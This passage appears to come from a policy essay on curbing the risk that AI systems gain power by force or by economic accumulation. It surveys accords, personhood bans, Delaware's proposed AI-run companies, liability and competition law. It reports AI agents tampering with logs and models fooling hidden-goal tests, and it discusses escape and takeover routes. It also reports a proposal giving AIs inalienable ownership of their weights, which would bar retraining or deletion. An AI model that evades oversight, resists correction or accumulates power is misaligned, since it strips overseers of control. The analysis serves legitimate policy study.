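An outside evaluator can at least check whether repairs work. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees everything. The accord leaves open whether governments will later make these measures law.

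The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Auditors report serious problems to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a model. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported in December that the signers had since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by that January date.

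Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a presidential order in June had already set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before their public release. This scrutiny comes too late for a model its developer already uses for research. The same firm reports that a new federal Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from 4 October, until around the start of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

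The European Union has stronger formal powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, require a developer to withdraw one from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026. But they mainly cover models on the market, so a developer could withdraw its model from Europe and keep using it for research in California.

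An agreement between governments could make every company slow down at once, so none would lose ground to its rivals by doing so. No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may become. To enforce such a treaty, inspectors would have to count chips and see how data centres use them, so governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms to make large, visible data centres unnecessary, and a government could then cheat in secret. An agreement that one major state broke might be worse than none, because that state would gain a lead that the others had given up.

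### Before an AI is too costly to remove

| Lever | Who holds it | When it stops working | Main cost | In place by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on who may own assets or direct a company | Legislatures and courts | Once willing human front men are easy to find | Loss of some useful AI-run businesses | A few American states deny AI personhood |
| Identity checks | Banks, cloud companies and regulators | Once AI systems control companies that pass the checks | Paperwork and loss of privacy | Routine at banks, patchy elsewhere |
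| Liability | Legislatures, courts and insurers | When damage exceeds the company's assets, or nobody complains | Fewer risky but useful products | Yes |
| Competition law | Competition authorities | Once customers have nothing to switch to | Slow cases, smaller and costlier suppliers | Yes, but aimed at companies, not models |
| Human ability to run essential services | Employers and ministries | Once the last people who know the work retire | Salaries and training every year | In some industries |

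Several American states have started by limiting AI's legal status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, and bills were pending in five other states in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Utah's law also stops courts from recognising land, plants and bodies of water as legal persons, Fox News reports. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March, but it seems not to have become law. In June, High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described an act on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules.

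The sponsors were mostly worried about who would take the blame. Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies should not be able to shift responsibility for a car crash onto an AI (Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026)).

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would be a bigger obstacle to accumulation than a ban on AI personhood alone. It would also bar an AI from serving as a director, officer or manager of any company, and from owning land, financial accounts or digital assets. Whatever an AI earned would belong to the person responsible for it. Ohio's budget office expects the bill to have no direct cost to the state (Meeker, 2025, *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*).

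A cooperative human could get around much of this. If Andon Labs called Luna an adviser instead of a manager and signed whatever Luna recommended, the shop might comply with the bill without changing how it runs. Another gap is that the law varies by jurisdiction. By Bayern's argument, one permissive jurisdiction would probably be enough, and Delaware is considering becoming one for AI-managed companies.

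Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, as Quinn (2026) notes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. State officials have published a draft law for an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that an AIC could own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, with no directors or employees. Unlike Bayern's memberless company, it would still need a member, either a person or another company, to supply its capital, but that member would usually not be liable for its debts.

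John Nay, who runs a legal AI company, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, make the case for the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They recall Nay's 2023 argument that some states have no clear legal bar to a company run by an AI agent. They think a recognised legal form would make such an agent's conduct traceable and give its victims someone to sue.

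The draft includes useful safeguards. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would have a committee of officials, lawyers and AI specialists admit companies to a 30-month trial programme. Applicants would have to swear that they can shut down their agent, open their records to the state and report adverse events. A front man who quietly obeys an AI today has made no such promises. However, the committee could exempt applicants from other state laws, and its decisions could not be reviewed under Delaware's administrative procedures act. Quinn reports that many of the records would also be exempt from public disclosure. Fasken adds that the state would rely on the agent's log to check what it had done, and that agents in recent incidents have tampered with logs.

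Delaware state legislator Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that protecting owners from liability would encourage them to use riskier models (*Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). James Comer, who chairs the main investigative committee of the US House of Representatives, expressed a similar fear in October and demanded the state's documents (WHYY News, *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*). The proposal was still a draft in late November, and the legislature returns in January 2027.

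The whole act would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. By then, AICs would have customers and creditors who wanted them to stay in business. Fees and taxes from companies already supply about a third of Delaware's revenue, so the state might be as reluctant to close a profitable business as the British Parliament was to close the East India Company.

The Regulatory Review criticises the personhood bans for never expiring. It suggests having them lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, in case the science of AI consciousness changes. That is sensible for deciding what AI systems deserve, but a permanent ban may be a better barrier to economic accumulation, since rich AI-run businesses could lobby legislators to let a temporary one lapse.

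Rules about ownership achieve little if nobody can tell who controls an account. Banks already have to ask their customers this. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but the rule would not have covered an American front company. AI agents could also carry a credential that names the person responsible whenever they make a payment or sign a contract. A front man could still give his real name, but an investigator could see that he, or one AI model, was behind four hundred small companies.

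That would matter because AI-run companies would be cheap to create. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that owners could make a capital requirement for each company ineffective by splitting one business into many. For example, an owner with $50 million in one company could lose all of it in a lawsuit, but if he spread the money evenly over fifty companies, a lawsuit against one would cost him at most $1 million. Zucca adds that a defect in a shared model could cause harm through all the companies at once, while under current rules the model's developer would pay for only a small fraction of the damage.

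Some jurisdictions have made it harder for developers to avoid liability. A 2025 California law bars them from claiming in their defense that their AI acted autonomously (Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI*, 2025). States can use older laws too. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot harmed children and deceived adults (Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Insurers are also excluding generative AI from cover, with 2,369 such filings in force across 49 states in mid-2026 (RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?*). A company that can't insure its AI has a good reason to keep a person in charge.

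But a lawsuit requires someone who has been harmed, and an AI that pays wages on time for ten years while making itself impossible to replace gives nobody grounds to sue.

Competition authorities don't need to wait until someone is harmed, but they measure concentration by company and may need to measure it by AI model. The usual American measure adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, and the 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Ten payroll companies with 10% each score 10 × 10² = 1,000, well below that threshold. If seven of them run on the same model and the other three each use a different one, the score by model is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. American law also generally allows a company to win a monopoly by offering a better product, so the authorities might never have a case against an AI that grew by being good at payroll.

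The last option is to keep people able to do the work. Each of the 1,000 public bodies in the earlier example saved £10 million a year by giving a job to an AI. Keeping forty trained people at £50,000 each would cost a body £2 million of that. This is a lot to spend on insurance, but it leaves most of the saving. A European Union law on digital resilience, which has applied since January 2025, already requires financial firms to plan how they would leave important technology suppliers. But a plan to switch from one AI supplier to another would not preserve any human skill. A better test would be to run the service without AI for a week each year and see what fails.

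### The case for letting AIs own property

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want the law to move in the opposite direction from Ohio's bill. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that people and misaligned AIs will by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking is better against a peaceful opponent (5 instead of 3) and against a hostile one (1 instead of 0), so both attack and get 1 each, even though both would have got 3 by keeping the peace.

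Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. Peace would then also bring the gains from many years of trade. If these are worth T to each side, an AI facing peaceful people does better by keeping the peace when

3 + T > 5

so T has to be greater than 2. A right not to suffer needless harm would add nothing to T, and they expect it to have little effect.

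Attacking is still the better response to an attack, since it gives a payoff of 1 rather than 0. Property rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Each side has to trust the other not to attack, and an AI might doubt a promise that the next parliament could repeal.

The gains from trade also depend on AIs needing something that people have. Once an AI can repair and supply itself, trading with people may be worth less to it than taking their land and energy. By then, it may have spent years building up wealth under the protection of the courts, with no need for a front man. The main objection to the proposal is that, although it weakens the motive for a violent takeover while AIs still need people, it also helps them become independent.

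*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving each AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. It argues that AIs would have their own reasons to uphold this, including protection from one another. But such a right would presumably stop a developer from deleting or retraining a misaligned model. The paper also leaves open how the law should count AIs that can copy themselves. If each copy counted separately, an AI could get around a limit of $1 million per AI by copying itself.

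*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law would pose no substantive obstacle to switching off an AI that had rights, and that courts balance conflicting rights all the time. It is responding to critics who worry that rights for AIs would outlaw an off-switch. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it. A law could therefore let officials switch off a dangerous AI at once and hold a hearing afterwards.

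This is a reasonable answer for an emergency, but it helps less on the gradual route, where a court might readily permit a shutdown that the country couldn't afford.

Legislators could compromise, for example by letting AIs earn and spend money but not buy power stations or voting shares, with a single limit for all copies of a model. Each restriction would make accumulation harder but would also lower T. The proposal seems most useful while AIs are dangerous but still need people, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

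### When one lever weakens another

Measures against one route can make the other more likely. Securing model weights keeps a misaligned model from spreading, but it also keeps rivals from catching up, so the leader's advantage lasts longer. Putting all frontier research into one closely supervised project would make inspection easier, but that project would also be the best placed to gain a decisive strategic advantage if the inspectors missed something.

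Spreading AI widely has the reverse effect. If many companies and countries have models of similar strength, no single system can easily overpower the rest. Defenders also benefit, as Hugging Face did when it used an open model to analyse the attack on its systems. But more organisations also come to depend on AI, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

Slowing only the leader narrows its lead but may put a less careful developer in front. Sytsma's simulations also suggest that restrictions on a leader rarely prevent an extreme gap once its AI research becomes self-reinforcing. Slowing every developer avoids putting a less careful one in front, but organisations can keep delegating work to existing models while training is halted. OpenAI's September pause, for example, applied to the company's own research, and its customers could keep handing work to the models they already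 had. If the odds of AI-controlled wealth kept doubling every year, they would quadruple during a two-year halt. AI-controlled wealth might grow more slowly without new models, but a long halt would still need some limit on what organisations delegate to AI.

A few measures help against both routes without an obvious trade-off. Tests for hidden goals are useful whether an AI plans to seize power or buy it, as long as evaluators have enough access and the models can't fool them. Identity checks on buyers of computing power would make it harder for an escaped model to run copies of itself and for a wealthy model to expand unnoticed. Reporting incidents promptly would give officials evidence about either route.

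Practice at running essential services without AI belongs in the same group. People usually recommend it to guard against slow dependence, but it would also help governments act faster in a sudden crisis. If officials know that hospitals and payrolls can manage for a month without AI, they can order a shutdown on the first night, while the evidence is still uncertain.
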